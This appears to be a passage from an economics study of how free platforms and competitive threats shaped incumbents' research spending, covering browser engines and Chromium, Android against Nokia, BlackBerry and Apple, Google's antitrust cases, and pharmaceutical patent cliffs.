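In February 2013 Opera, a small Norwegian company, announced that its new products would use WebKit, V8 and other parts of Chromium instead of Presto, the engine it had developed itself since 1995. Opera's *300 Million Users and Move to WebKit* explained that WebKit now supported web standards well enough that staff rebuilding the same features could be improving the rest of the browser instead. Opera also expected its browser to work with more websites, because many mobile sites had been tested only in WebKit browsers. It promised to contribute improvements to WebKit and Chromium. Two months later Google split its engine from WebKit and named the new version Blink, and Opera switched to it.

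Microsoft tried to keep an independent engine. In 2015 it replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, for which it rewrote much of the old engine. Few people switched, even though Edge came with Windows 10. In December 2018 Microsoft announced that it would rebuild Edge on Chromium so that websites would work better for its customers and developers would have fewer browser differences to handle (Microsoft, 2018). It released the new Edge in January 2020. V8 also replaced Chakra, the JavaScript engine Microsoft had written to catch up with Chrome.

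SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Microsoft would also stop tying Edge releases to Windows updates so that engineers could deliver new features more often. Microsoft could have done this with its own engine, so compatibility better explains the move to Chromium. Web developers test their pages in the most popular browser, and when a page fails in another one, users tend to blame the browser. The maker of a less popular engine then has to spend time copying the leader's behaviour, which isn't frontier investment because it only helps its product catch up.

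An engine also costs roughly the same to develop however many people use it. Suppose it costs $100 million a year, about what Microsoft spent on Internet Explorer in the late 1990s, and each user brings in 60 cents a year from search, as Mozilla's users did in 2007. The browser then needs about 167 million users to pay for the engine. With 2 billion users, the engine costs five cents per user a year. Opera had 300 million users, but many of them were on phones and probably brought in less, and Opera had other costs.

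### Mozilla's cuts and the engines that remain

Mozilla kept its own engine, Gecko, and for a time researched a replacement. Its Servo project used a new programming language, Rust, to divide the work of displaying a page among several processor cores and to prevent common memory errors that attackers exploit. Mozilla moved part of Servo into Firefox in 2017, and the browser became noticeably faster.

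In August 2020 Mozilla cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, after cutting about 70 that January. The August cuts ended most of its work on Servo, which outside developers later continued. Mozilla blamed the pandemic's effect on its income, but Firefox had been losing users to Chrome for years, and search income depends on the number of users. Servo is the clearest case in the browser market of a company stopping frontier work when its income came under pressure.

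In 2008 four engines had substantial use: Microsoft's, Mozilla's, Apple's and Opera's. By 2020 there were three: Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko. Blink began as a copy of WebKit. Apple has the money and a strong reason to keep its engine, because Safari comes with every iPhone and Apple long required other iPhone browsers to use WebKit. Gecko's position is weaker. Mozilla argues that without competing engines there would be no push to make the web faster or safer, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

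A new engine is still possible. The non-profit Ladybird project has been writing one from scratch, with far fewer engineers than Google has, but it had not released a finished browser by the end of 2025.

### Who pays for Chromium

Anyone can contribute to Chromium, but Google does nearly all the work. Pichai testified in April 2025 that Google wrote more than 90% of the code, and about 94% in the previous year (Vasant, 2025, *Google CEO slams forced sale of Chrome as 'de facto' divestiture*). More than two dozen browsers use Chromium, according to Google's brief, so most of their makers get an engine for much less than it would cost to build one. Many more companies share the work of developing Linux.

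Pichai put Google's spending on Chrome at more than $1 billion in the previous year and "tens of billions" over the past decade. Even $20 billion over ten years would average $2 billion a year, so the first figure may be a cautious minimum or the second may include more than development. Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, put spending on Chromium at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Fortune. Chromium is only part of Chrome, so the two witnesses don't necessarily disagree.

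Google had a reason to stress these sums in court, because the government wanted to make it sell Chrome and Chromium. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technical Feasibility of Divesting Google Chrome* (2025) argues that another owner could maintain Chromium, since Apple and Mozilla have long developed competitive engines with smaller teams and without Google's internal tools. This makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that a new owner would choose to spend as much as Google. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition, feared that investment would collapse after a forced sale.

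Google spends far more on access to other companies' users than on its own browser. In 2021 it paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers more than $26 billion for favourable placement of its search engine. In 2022 it paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion. Analysts cited by PPC Land estimate that Mozilla receives $400 million to $450 million a year, eight or nine times its search royalties in 2005. The money makes up 80% of Mozilla's operating budget, according to American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

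Google's search advertising therefore pays for Blink directly and for most of Gecko through payments to Mozilla. Apple could afford WebKit without Google's money. If Google lost the advertising income, or the right to make the payments, Blink and Gecko, two of the three remaining engines, would be at risk together.

### What the search ruling changed

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through exclusive contracts for default placement. The US Department of Justice then asked him to make Google sell Chrome and to ban nearly all of its payments for placement.

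Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. He found that Google's success also owed much to lawful causes, such as the quality of its search engine, and that selling Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the search market to rivals. Chrome relies on Google's systems for sign-in, security and data storage, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could reproduce them without making the browser worse. He was also concerned about Chromium and the products that use it.

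Mehta thought the case for a payment ban was sound in principle, because the payments gave companies a strong reason never to switch from Google. But he expected many of them to keep Google as the default even without payment, since customers prefer it. Google would then keep the same searches and save tens of billions of dollars, while browser makers lost the income from those payments. A Mozilla executive testified that lower payments could start a downward spiral and put Firefox out of business. Opera said it would struggle to keep investing in new features for American users.

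The ruling bans exclusive contracts and lets browser makers choose a different default each year. Google may still pay for placement, so Firefox kept its main source of money. A yearly choice gives other search or AI companies more chances to outbid Google, if they can afford to. Mehta said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

The remedies took effect in February 2026, and Google appealed the whole ruling that May, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The US Department of Justice also appealed. Its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in October, argues that Mehta rejected the payment ban without first deciding whether competition could recover without one. The cross-appeal concerns those payments, not a sale of Chrome. The appeals court scheduled arguments for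 January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026). The payments continue in the meantime, but Mozilla cannot count on them lasting as long as it takes to develop an engine.

### AI companies build on Chromium

The AI search company Perplexity released a browser called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas that October. Both use Chromium and add an AI assistant that can answer questions about the page on screen and carry out some tasks on websites for the user. Google and Microsoft were adding similar assistants to Chrome and Edge.

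OpenAI's reasons for releasing a browser resemble Google's in 2008. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, testified in the search case that Google didn't allow other companies' assistants seamless distribution on Chrome, according to Tech Policy Press. A company with its own browser doesn't need Google's permission to distribute its assistant there. OpenAI and Perplexity were also possible buyers of Chrome, and Perplexity made an unsolicited offer of $34.5 billion for it in August 2025. Neither company bought Chrome, but Chromium still let both release a browser that worked with existing websites without spending years on an engine.

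Investors also saw value in browsers that use someone else's engine. In September 2025 the software company Atlassian agreed to pay $610 million for The Browser Company, whose Arc and Dia browsers run on Chromium.

These products show that new investment went into the layer above the engine. They are weaker evidence that money moved there from engine development, because Perplexity and OpenAI had never paid for an engine. Opera and Microsoft are better examples of that shift, since both stopped developing their own engines and continued to develop browsers, but neither published how much of the savings it spent on browser development.

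AI companies depend on Google for search data as well as code. Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of that data with qualified competitors, and Google has asked the appeals court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the order.

### How much the free engine caused

Google published Chromium's code on the day it launched Chrome, but Microsoft kept building its own engine for another ten years, so free code alone was evidently not enough to make it stop. Chrome first had to win so many users that developers tested their sites mainly for it. By then, Microsoft was paying for an engine that made its browser less compatible and attracted few customers. Opera's decision to drop its own engine owed less to Google, because WebKit was already open and dominated phone browsers, and Opera could have switched to it even if Chromium had never existed.

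The order of events fits Aghion and colleagues' account of escaping competition, in which firms that fall too far behind give up. But because Chromium was free, Opera and Microsoft could stop developing their own engines and still compete on other browser features. Without a free engine, they would have had to license one or leave the browser market.

Some of the discontinued engine work was duplication, and users lost little when it ended. The loss of independent ideas is harder to measure. Google had no part in starting Rust or Servo, and engineers have fewer places to try such projects in a market with one main engine. No reliable measure shows whether the best browser has improved faster or more slowly since 2020.

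Google has kept developing Chrome despite leading the market for more than a decade, whereas Microsoft stopped developing Internet Explorer in 2001. Microsoft feared that better browsers would weaken Windows, but Google earns more when people use the web more. This is probably the main reason Google still spends at least a billion dollars a year on a free browser, though competition from Apple may also contribute. Google would have less reason to spend this money if people switched from web search to AI assistants it did not own.

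## Free Android and rival phone platforms, 2007–2026

Google had the same reasons to pay for phone software as for a browser, since people would search more and Google could set the default search engine. In 2005 Google bought Android, a small company developing phone software. In November 2007 it announced that phone makers would be able to use the finished operating system for free, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008.

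Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007, more than a year before the first Android phone went on sale, and Google reworked its plans after seeing it. Established smartphone companies were therefore already competing with a better product when the free one arrived. These companies included Nokia of Finland, the world's largest phone maker; Research In Motion of Canada, which made the BlackBerry and later took its name; and Microsoft, which licensed a phone version of Windows to other manufacturers.

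### What Google gave away and what it kept

Android uses the Linux kernel, and Google publishes the main parts of the rest of the system as the Android Open Source Project. The licence lets anyone change this code and distribute a system based on it without paying a fee, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). A phone that runs only the open code can make calls and browse the web, but it lacks the Play Store, where most people get apps, and background services that many apps need. Google keeps these closed, and a phone maker needs a contract to install them.

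A press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds Google’s fine of around €4.1 billion* (2026), describes three kinds of contract that Google used:

- Distribution agreements gave a phone maker the Play Store only if it also installed Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements gave it Google's apps only if it promised not to sell devices with versions of Android that Google had not approved.
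- Revenue share agreements gave phone makers and mobile networks part of Google's advertising income if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

Google earned money from Android through search advertising and a share of Play Store spending. In January 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android, told a court that the system had brought in $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since 2008. Google does not publish such figures, and Oracle had a reason to choose high ones.

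Huawei's experience showed how much Google's closed apps mattered to phone sales outside China. In May 2019 the American government restricted exports to the Chinese company, which could then no longer install those apps on new phones. It could still use Android's open code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed. In China, where phones did not carry Google's apps anyway, its sales held up until further restrictions cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2020.

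### Nokia's changes of plan

Nokia sold almost 40% of the world's mobile phones in early 2008. Its smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system from a company that Nokia had founded with Ericsson, Motorola and Psion in 1998. Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues interviewed 28 former Nokia executives and industry experts for *The curse of agility* (2019), which traces some of Symbian's problems to this shared ownership. The owners wanted different things from the software and ended up with three types of Symbian.

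In 2008 Nokia bought out its partners and promised to publish Symbian's code, which became fully open in February 2010. Other phone makers could now use Symbian for free, like Android. Samsung and Sony Ericsson still dropped it later that year, so price was evidently not its main weakness. People still disagree about whether opening the code slowed Nokia down. The Register (2011) quotes one account that put the extra work at no more than a couple of weeks per developer on average, but notes that other accounts differ.

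Nokia hired Stephen Elop from Microsoft as chief executive in September 2010, and the following February he chose Microsoft's Windows Phone for Nokia's smartphones. Nokia had also considered Android, but its managers feared that Nokia would become one of many companies selling hardware with the same software and that Google would control the system. Some people interviewed by Lamberg and colleagues thought Microsoft was the only realistic choice left by then.

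Nokia owed Microsoft royalties for the software, but Microsoft also paid Nokia a fixed sum every quarter to support the new platform. In its 2012 accounts, Nokia expected these payments to slightly exceed the minimum royalties over the life of the agreement. Microsoft was therefore giving its most important customer the software for roughly nothing, most likely because its rival Android was free.

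With his announcement, Elop also told customers that Symbian had no future, about nine months before Nokia had a Windows phone to sell. Sales at Nokia's phone business fell from €29.1 billion in 2010 to €15.7 billion in 2012.

### Microsoft, BlackBerry and Apple

Microsoft had charged phone makers a licence fee for years, but few of them wanted to pay for Windows when Android was free. In April 2014 Microsoft stopped charging for Windows on phones and small tablets. Android was not quite free, because many phone makers paid Microsoft for patents that it said Android used. Court papers showed that Samsung alone had paid Microsoft more than $1 billion in a year.

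That same month, Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business, which it had announced in 2013 at about $7.2 billion. In July 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion and announced up to 7,800 job cuts, mostly in phones. A write-off records that a business is worth less than its owner paid for it, so it does not measure research spending. Microsoft's total research spending kept growing as it concentrated on its cloud services.

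BlackBerry phones were popular with businesses for their keyboards and secure email. In November 2008 BlackBerry's maker released the Storm, a touchscreen phone it had rushed to finish because the American network Verizon wanted a rival to the iPhone. The screen and software worked badly, and many customers returned it. This is one of the clearest signs of racing in the phone market, but the cause was the iPhone rather than Android, which had only just gone on sale.

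BlackBerry then bought QNX, a maker of operating systems for cars and industrial machines, and used its software to build a new phone system, BlackBerry 10. It came out in January 2013, when most app developers were already writing for Apple and Android. BlackBerry sold its first Android phone in 2015, and in September 2016 it announced it would stop designing phones and concentrate on software.

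Apple never licensed the iPhone's operating system. It sold the software only as part of its own devices and kept the code for the main parts private.

### What the companies spent

The table gives research and development spending from the companies' annual reports, followed by R&D intensity. Nokia's figures are in euros and cover the whole group, including network equipment and digital maps. Apple's fiscal year ends in September. BlackBerry's ends around the end of February, so its 2007 row covers March 2007 to February 2008.

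| Year | Nokia (€ billion) | Nokia, share of sales | BlackBerry ($ billion) | BlackBerry, share of sales | Apple ($ billion) | Apple, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.9 | 9.5% | 0.2 | 7.8% | 0.7 | 3.7% |
| 2007 | 5.6 | 11.0% | 0.4 | 6.0% | 0.8 | 3.2% |
| 2008 | 6.0 | 11.8% | 0.7 | 6.2% | 1.1 | 3.0% |
| 2009 | 5.9 | 14.4% | 1.0 | 6.5% | 1.3 | 3.1% |
| 2010 | 5.9 | 13.8% | 1.4 | 6.8% | 1.8 | 2.7% |
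| 2011 | 5.6 | 14.4% | 1.6 | 8.5% | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| 2012 | 4.8 | 15.8% | 1.5 | 13.6% | 3.4 | 2.2% |
| 2013 | – | – | 1.3 | 18.9% | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| 2014 | – | – | 0.7 | 21.3% | 6.0 | 3.3% |
| 2015 | – | – | 0.5 | 21.7% | 8.1 | 3.5% |
| 2016 | – | – | 0.3 | 23.4% | 10.0 | 4.7% |

Nokia's row stops at 2012 because the company agreed to sell its phone business in 2013, and its later accounts mostly cover network equipment. The jump in 2007 came partly from merging its network business with Siemens's.

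Nokia, like Sun, kept its research budget nearly level while its sales fell. Between 2008 and 2011, group sales fell by 24% but research spending fell by only 6%. The larger cuts came once the phone business was collapsing. In 2012 that business spent 24% less on research than in 2011, but research spending rose from 10.2% to 11.8% of its sales because sales fell by 34%.

BlackBerry shows even more clearly that R&D intensity can mislead. Its research spending fell by 80% between 2011 and 2016, but the share of sales it spent on research nearly tripled because its sales fell even faster.

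Articles about Nokia often repeat that it spent $40 billion on research in a decade, nearly four times as much as Apple. The claim comes from a July 2012 Wall Street Journal report, "Nokia's Bad Call on Smartphones", quoted in 1x57's *R&D spending by the big three in smartphones*. According to CJR's *The WSJ on the fall of Nokia* (2012), the Journal also described a touchscreen phone that a Nokia team had shown more than seven years before the iPhone.

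Apple's annual reports for fiscal years 2002 to 2011 confirm its side of the comparison, adding up to about $10 billion. Nokia's total is harder to reconcile with its accounts. Those for 2008 and later years show group spending of about €29 billion from 2007 to 2011, which is already about $40 billion at the exchange rates of the time, for only five years. The Journal's ten-year figure must leave out part of the group, probably the network equipment business.

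Apple also caught up quickly, which the ten-year ratio doesn't show. In 2011 Nokia's phone business spent about $3.4 billion on research, compared with $2.4 billion for the whole of Apple. In 2012 the phone business spent about $2.4 billion and Apple spent $3.4 billion.

### Why Nokia got so little for its money

Nokia put almost 80% of its research money into software under Jorma Ollila, its chief executive until 2006, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Investment Executive's *Nokia’s hang up smart phones* summarizes.

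Much of that money went into old code. Symbian's designers had written it for phones with little memory and slow processors, and in the early 2000s it was probably the most efficient phone system on the market. But engineers could not easily change one part without affecting the others. Nokia adapted the software to each new phone, and it introduced 36 models in 2004 alone, so it ended up with dozens of versions that were not fully compatible. Outside developers could not be sure that an app written for one Symbian phone would run on another. Rewriting the same system for each model counts as research and development in the accounts, but little of it is frontier investment.

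Nokia also earned most of its revenue from cheap phones, and around 2007 its managers chose a processor suited to those phones. Its expensive phones then had less computing power than competitors' phones but had to offer the same features. One former executive told Lamberg and colleagues that Nokia was cautious about any project that might threaten its best-selling Symbian phones. This is close to Arrow's argument that a firm has little reason to develop a product whose profits would replace those it already earns.

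Nokia's organization made these problems worse. Its separate business units for ordinary phones, multimedia phones and business phones competed with each other, and it made major changes to its structure almost every year. Its top management team had no chief technology officer from about 2007 until 2010. Paul Jacobs, the head of the chip maker Qualcomm, recalled in PhoneArena's *Nokia missed the boat with early prototypes* that Nokia might spend six to nine months assessing a new technology, and that the opportunity had often gone by then.

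When Nokia did act, it started too many projects. Lamberg and colleagues list seven operating systems that it worked on after the iPhone appeared. Maemo, which used Linux, was already on sale in phones when Nokia gave it up in 2010 to build MeeGo with Intel. Only one phone, the N9, shipped with MeeGo, and it went on sale after Nokia had chosen Windows. Meltemi, a system for cheap phones, was never released. Lamberg and colleagues conclude that Nokia stayed with Symbian too long and switched between possible replacements too quickly, so that it had no replacement of its own ready in 2011.

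More money would probably not have helped Nokia. It spent almost €19 billion buying back shares in the period Lamberg and colleagues studied, so it could have afforded a larger research budget if its managers had wanted one.

The evidence for these explanations is mostly what people remembered after Nokia had failed. Lamberg and colleagues had no access to the company's archives and deliberately sought out people with a technical background, who may be quick to blame non-technical managers. Other researchers spoke with more than 50 Nokia managers, and INSEAD Knowledge's *What could have saved Nokia and what can other companies learn* also describes departments that put their own status ahead of working together. The two studies differ on how far any single cause explains the failure, but both found harmful rivalry inside the company.

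### The iPhone's effect and Android's

Nokia's troubles began before Android could have caused them. Operating profit at its phone business fell by 23% in 2008, and Android phones were on sale for only the last ten weeks of that year. The iPhone can't have caused much of the fall either, since Apple sold about 14 million iPhones that year while Nokia sold about 468 million phones. The recession was probably the main cause.

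The iPhone changed what customers expected from an expensive phone. It had a large touchscreen, a proper web browser and, from July 2008, an app store. Symbian was poorly suited to these features, so Nokia would have had to replace it even if Android had never existed.

Android brought similar phones to people who could not afford an iPhone. Samsung, HTC and many Chinese companies could sell touchscreen phones without paying for their own operating system. According to Nokia's accounts for 2010, its smartphone sales rose by 48% that year in a market that grew by 63%, and its average smartphone price fell from €187 to €147. Part of the fall in price came from Nokia selling more cheap models. But Apple did not compete at the cheap end of the market, so most of the outside pressure must have come from other companies, and more and more of them used Android. In 2012 Nokia blamed fierce price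 competition and its own lack of affordable touchscreen phones.

Android also left most phone makers with no reason to pay for an operating system. App developers write first for the systems with the most users, and by 2013 almost four in five new smartphones ran Android. A company with a small share of the market could spend a billion dollars on a good system and still have too few apps, as BlackBerry did. A similar problem led Opera and Microsoft to give up their browser engines, but a browser maker could adopt the leading engine and keep its own product. Nokia's managers thought that adopting Android would leave them with no product worth paying extra for.

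HTC's experience suggests they had a point. It made the first Android phone and was one of the leading smartphone makers in the United States around 2011, but its phones ran the same software as other Android phones, and within a few years it was losing money. Samsung did well with Android, helped by making its own screens and memory chips. Nokia had strong hardware too, so it is impossible to know whether it would have fared like HTC or Samsung.

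### Why Apple could keep investing

Apple increased its research spending almost thirteenfold between 2007 and 2016. It never sold the iPhone's operating system separately, so Android, which was free, did not replace a product that Apple charged for. Anyone who wanted the iPhone's software and its close fit with the hardware had to buy an iPhone. Android made other manufacturers' phones cheaper and more alike, but it did not produce a cheap copy of the iPhone. The iPhone brought in $155 billion in fiscal year 2015, about two-thirds of Apple's sales.

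The rise in Apple's R&D spending does not show that Android caused it. Apple's sales grew almost ninefold in the same period, and a company growing that fast would have expanded its research anyway. Apple spent its smallest share of sales on R&D in 2011 and 2012, when Android was spreading fastest. The R&D totals also include work on Macs, tablets, watches and the processors that Apple began designing for itself.

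There is better evidence that Android influenced what Apple worked on. Documents from Apple's patent lawsuit against Samsung included an internal Apple presentation from 2013 headed "Consumers want what we don't have". It showed that the market's growth was coming from phones larger or cheaper than the iPhone. Apple released two larger iPhones in September 2014, and they sold very well.

Smartphones kept improving while Nokia, BlackBerry and Microsoft dropped out. Apple, Google, Samsung and chip makers such as Qualcomm paid for much of the new work, so a study of only the incumbents of 2007 would greatly understate the progress. But the number of widely used phone operating systems fell to two, and several designs that engineers admired, including MeeGo and BlackBerry 10, did not outlast the phone businesses that had paid for them.

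### Google's contracts in court

Google's free distribution of Android depended on the contracts for its apps. In July 2018 the European Commission ruled that all three kinds of contract broke competition law and fined Google €4.34 billion, because it found that the contracts together protected Google's dominance in search.

The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in September 2022. It rejected the part about revenue share agreements because the Commission had not provided enough evidence, and it reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice dismissed that appeal on 2 July 2026, which ended the case.

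The judges accepted that people tend to keep the apps that come with a phone, and that Google had not shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained its success. They also agreed that the anti-fragmentation agreements could limit the market for other versions of Android. A company that wanted to build a better Android from the open code would have struggled to find a phone maker to sell it, because most large ones had promised Google not to. The agreements therefore discouraged other companies from investing in their own versions, even though Android's licence allowed them to build on the code.

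The ruling does not show how much investment Europe lost. An economist would want to know what would have happened without the contracts, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to work that out.

Business Standard's *Google loses EU top court battle over $4.7 bn Android antitrust fine* quotes a Google statement that the ruling failed to recognize its investment in keeping Android "open, interoperable and free". When Google changed its European contracts in 2018, it argued that installing Search and Chrome had helped pay for Android, and it began charging phone makers for the Play Store and other apps on phones sold in Europe. It later added screens where users choose a search engine. Competitors can still claim damages in national courts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Dealt Final €4.1bn Blow by Europe's Top Court Over Android Dominance*.

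### A less open Android

Google has recently begun to share less of its work on Android, and to share it later. In March 2025 it moved all development to private systems, so outsiders see the code only when Google publishes it. That September it released an update for its phones and took two months to publish the code, as heise online's *Android* reports. Since January 2026 its policy has been to publish new code only twice a year. Google told reporters that this would simplify development and make the code more stable, and that the schedule for security patches would stay the same, according to LWN (2026). The licence has not changed, but anyone who builds an independent version of Android now has to wait longer for new features.

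A second change affects sideloading, or installing apps from outside the Play Store, which Android has always allowed. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it and prove their identity before people could install their apps in the normal way, wherever the apps came from. Google says that apps from the internet carry more than 50 times the malware risk of apps from the Play Store, and that anonymous accounts let scammers return under new names.

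Developers objected that this would end sideloading. Jacobs reports in *Android won't kill sideloading after all* that in November 2025 Google promised experienced users a way around the rule. These users must turn on a developer setting, restart the phone and wait a day before they can install an unregistered app, according to Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline*.

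The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 at participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google will start extending it to other countries in January 2027, and then over several months to every source of apps. Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations, but most installations come from the Play Store, so that figure is weak evidence about independent developers. In a June 2026 Google post, *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) claimed that registered apps accounted for nearly all installations from the Play Store but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere.

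*Your phone is about to stop being yours*, from the campaign site Keep Android Open, exaggerates when it warns that Google will block unregistered apps on every device "with no opt-out". Google offers experienced users a way around the block, and the rule covers only certified phones, which carry Google's own apps. LineageOS, a free version of Android without those apps, does not have to enforce it, according to Republic World's *LineageOS Rejects Google's New Sideloading Rules, Vows to Keep Android Open*. F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, has better grounds for calling the policy an "existential threat", because it distributes apps without asking their developers for identification and most of its potential users own certified phones. Google can set new conditions for those phones without changing Android's open licence, because their owners depend on software that Google never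 released under it.

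## Patent cliffs and drug makers' research, 2011–2026

A drug company usually knows years in advance when cheap copies of a medicine could arrive, because patents have expiry dates, whereas Nokia and BlackBerry had about a year's warning before the first Android phone went on sale. Investors use the term "patent cliff" for the steep fall in the original maker's sales when a major medicine loses legal protection.

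Drug makers tend to move their research out of markets with many generics, but counts of projects could not show whether total research rises or falls. The accounts of companies that have gone through a patent cliff and studies of how research follows expected profit help answer that question.

### Pfizer before and after Lipitor

Lipitor lowers cholesterol, and for years it was the world's best-selling medicine. Pfizer lost its exclusive right to sell it in the United States on 30 November 2011. Pfizer reported these sales for the year of the loss and the year after:

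| | 2011 ($ billion) | 2012 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipitor, United States | 5.0 | 0.9 | −81% |
| Lipitor, worldwide | 9.6 | 3.9 | −59% |
| All Pfizer products | 65.3 | 59.0 | −10% |

Lipitor's American sales were $61 million in the last quarter of 2012, compared with $816 million a year earlier. The earlier quarter already included a month of generic competition. These figures cover only the branded drug. Pfizer also sold generic atorvastatin, Lipitor's active ingredient, and counted those sales elsewhere.

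In February 2011, before the generics arrived, Pfizer lowered its research spending target for 2012 from $8.0–8.5 billion to $6.5–7.0 billion and said it would spend more on buying back its own shares. It also planned to work on fewer diseases and leave its research site in Sandwich, England. The site had 2,400 employees, according to CBS News, and the cuts fell mainly on allergy and respiratory disease, urology, general medicine and tissue repair.

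The cuts took longer than planned. Pfizer's adjusted research spending, which leaves out items such as acquisition costs, was still $7.3 billion in 2012. The table uses unadjusted figures from Pfizer's *2013 Annual Review*, which excludes the animal-health business from all three years because Pfizer disposed of it in 2013.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | R&D spending ($ billion) | R&D intensity | Share buybacks ($ billion) |
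|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 14.2% | 9.0 |
| 2012 | 54.7 | 7.5 | 13.7% | 8.2 |
| 2013 | 51.6 | 6.7 | 12.9% | 16.3 |

Sun and Nokia kept their research budgets nearly level as sales fell, so their R&D intensity rose. Pfizer's research spending fell 23% in two years while its revenue fell 15%, so its R&D intensity declined.

Pfizer had ample cash, with its operations bringing in $20.2 billion in 2011 and $16.7 billion in 2012. Over the three years in the table, it spent $33.5 billion buying back its own shares and $22.8 billion on research, though it paid for some of the buybacks by selling other businesses. In January 2013 its finance chief called buybacks "the case to beat" and said any other use of the money would have to offer a higher return.

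The loss of Lipitor was probably a major reason for the cuts, but not the only one. Ian Read, the chief executive, said in February 2011 that buybacks and lower research spending would make Pfizer more certain to meet its earnings-per-share target for 2012, the first full year without Lipitor's American protection. But Pfizer had also bought a rival, Wyeth, in October 2009, for $68 billion according to the Associated Press, and the merged company had two sets of laboratories. Pfizer did not count the new research cuts towards its savings target for the merger, although the merger might have led to some of them anyway. Read also wanted Pfizer's research to become more productive, which suggests that he was unhappy with the results of its spending.

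Pfizer learned little about what its next drug could earn when Lipitor's patent expired. The company had known for years that the protection would end, and a new cancer drug would have its own patents. The patent cliff reduced the income Pfizer could spend on research, but it did not make a successful new drug less profitable. If generics had arrived several years earlier than companies expected under the law, the reward for future research would have fallen too.

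### What an originator can do

The most ambitious response to a coming patent cliff is to develop a better medicine. Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol, would follow Lipitor, and spent about $800 million on it. It stopped development in December 2006 because more patients died on torcetrapib than in the comparison group. This was frontier investment, even though it failed. Pfizer continued its cholesterol research after Lipitor lost its patent protection. At the start of 2013 it was still testing another new kind of cholesterol drug, RN316, which it abandoned in 2016.

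A company can also buy medicines that others have developed. Pfizer gained full control of Lipitor by taking over Warner-Lambert in 2000. Products acquired with Wyeth added $18.1 billion to Pfizer's revenue in 2010, and by 2012 Wyeth's vaccine Prevnar 13 was bringing in nearly as much as Lipitor. The purchase price of an existing product pays the previous owners for work they have already done, so it isn't frontier investment, but the buyer's spending on further trials can be. The hope of such a sale also helps small companies raise money for research.

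Some acquisitions reduce research. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, found that companies were less likely to continue a project they had bought if it overlapped with one of their own products. They estimated that 5% to 7% of the acquisitions they studied served to eliminate a potential competitor.

Reformulation is cheaper and less risky than looking for a new drug. The company changes the dose or the way patients take the medicine, and patents the change. In September 2025 Merck won American approval for a version of its cancer drug Keytruda that a nurse can inject under the skin in a minute or two, whereas the original takes about half an hour to drip into a vein. This saves patients and hospitals time, but the active ingredient treats the same cancers, so it is at most a small medical advance.

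Further patents can delay copies even when the medicine hardly changes. AbbVie, which sells the arthritis drug Humira, obtained well over a hundred American patents on it. Biosimilars went on sale in Europe in 2018 but not in the United States until 2023, after AbbVie had settled lawsuits with their makers. Companies spend money filing and defending such patents, but little of it pays for better treatment.

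Settlements with generic makers can also set the date when copies arrive. Pfizer and the Indian company Ranbaxy, the first to challenge Lipitor's patents, settled their lawsuits in 2008 and agreed that Ranbaxy could sell its version in the United States from 30 November 2011. Some originators have paid the challenger to accept a later date, and the extra months of sales can fund research. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that paying challengers to delay can break competition law.

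Originators can also join the generic market by supplying an authorized generic. When Lipitor lost its protection, another company, Watson, began selling a generic that Pfizer made, and Pfizer received a large share of the revenue. A 2011 report by the US Federal Trade Commission found that an authorized generic reduces the first challenger's revenue by 40% to 52% during the challenger's 180 days of limited competition. An authorized generic is the same medicine at a lower price, so it involves no frontier investment either.

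Only two of these responses, new research and the further development of purchased projects, are clearly frontier investment. They are also the slowest, so a company that starts looking for a replacement drug a few years before a patent cliff will probably have to buy one.

### Improved drugs held back until generics threaten

Some companies already have a better, unreleased drug when generics threaten their old one. In their working paper *Competition and New Product Introductions* (2023, revised August 2024), Chu, Dasgupta and Ma tested whether this threat leads companies to release such drugs.

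An improved drug takes many of its customers from the company's own older one. Suppose the new drug would earn $60 million a year, but $55 million of that would come from patients who now take the old drug, and selling the new one would cost $10 million. The company would lose $5 million a year by launching it, so it waits. If generics are about to take 80% of those patients anyway, the company would give up only $11 million of old sales by launching and would come out $39 million ahead. This is Arrow's argument applied to the launch of a finished product instead of the research behind it.

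The data cover 851 branded drugs that 147 listed companies sold in the United States between 2010 and 2019. Generic makers challenged the patents on 300 of them under Paragraph IV. A challenge usually comes several years before any generic goes on sale, so researchers can see how companies respond to the threat before they lose any sales.

Chu and colleagues estimated how likely each drug was to face a patent challenge in the next quarter, using its age, sales and patents, the company's size and its recent launches. They matched each challenged drug with up to three unchallenged drugs from other companies that had been about as likely to be challenged. The comparison included 129 challenged drugs and 338 others, and ran from two years before each challenge to three years after it, or until a generic arrived. They measured the effect of a challenge as the change in launches at the challenged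 companies minus the change at the others.

| New products | Average chance of a launch in a quarter | Increase after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.1% | 2.8 points |
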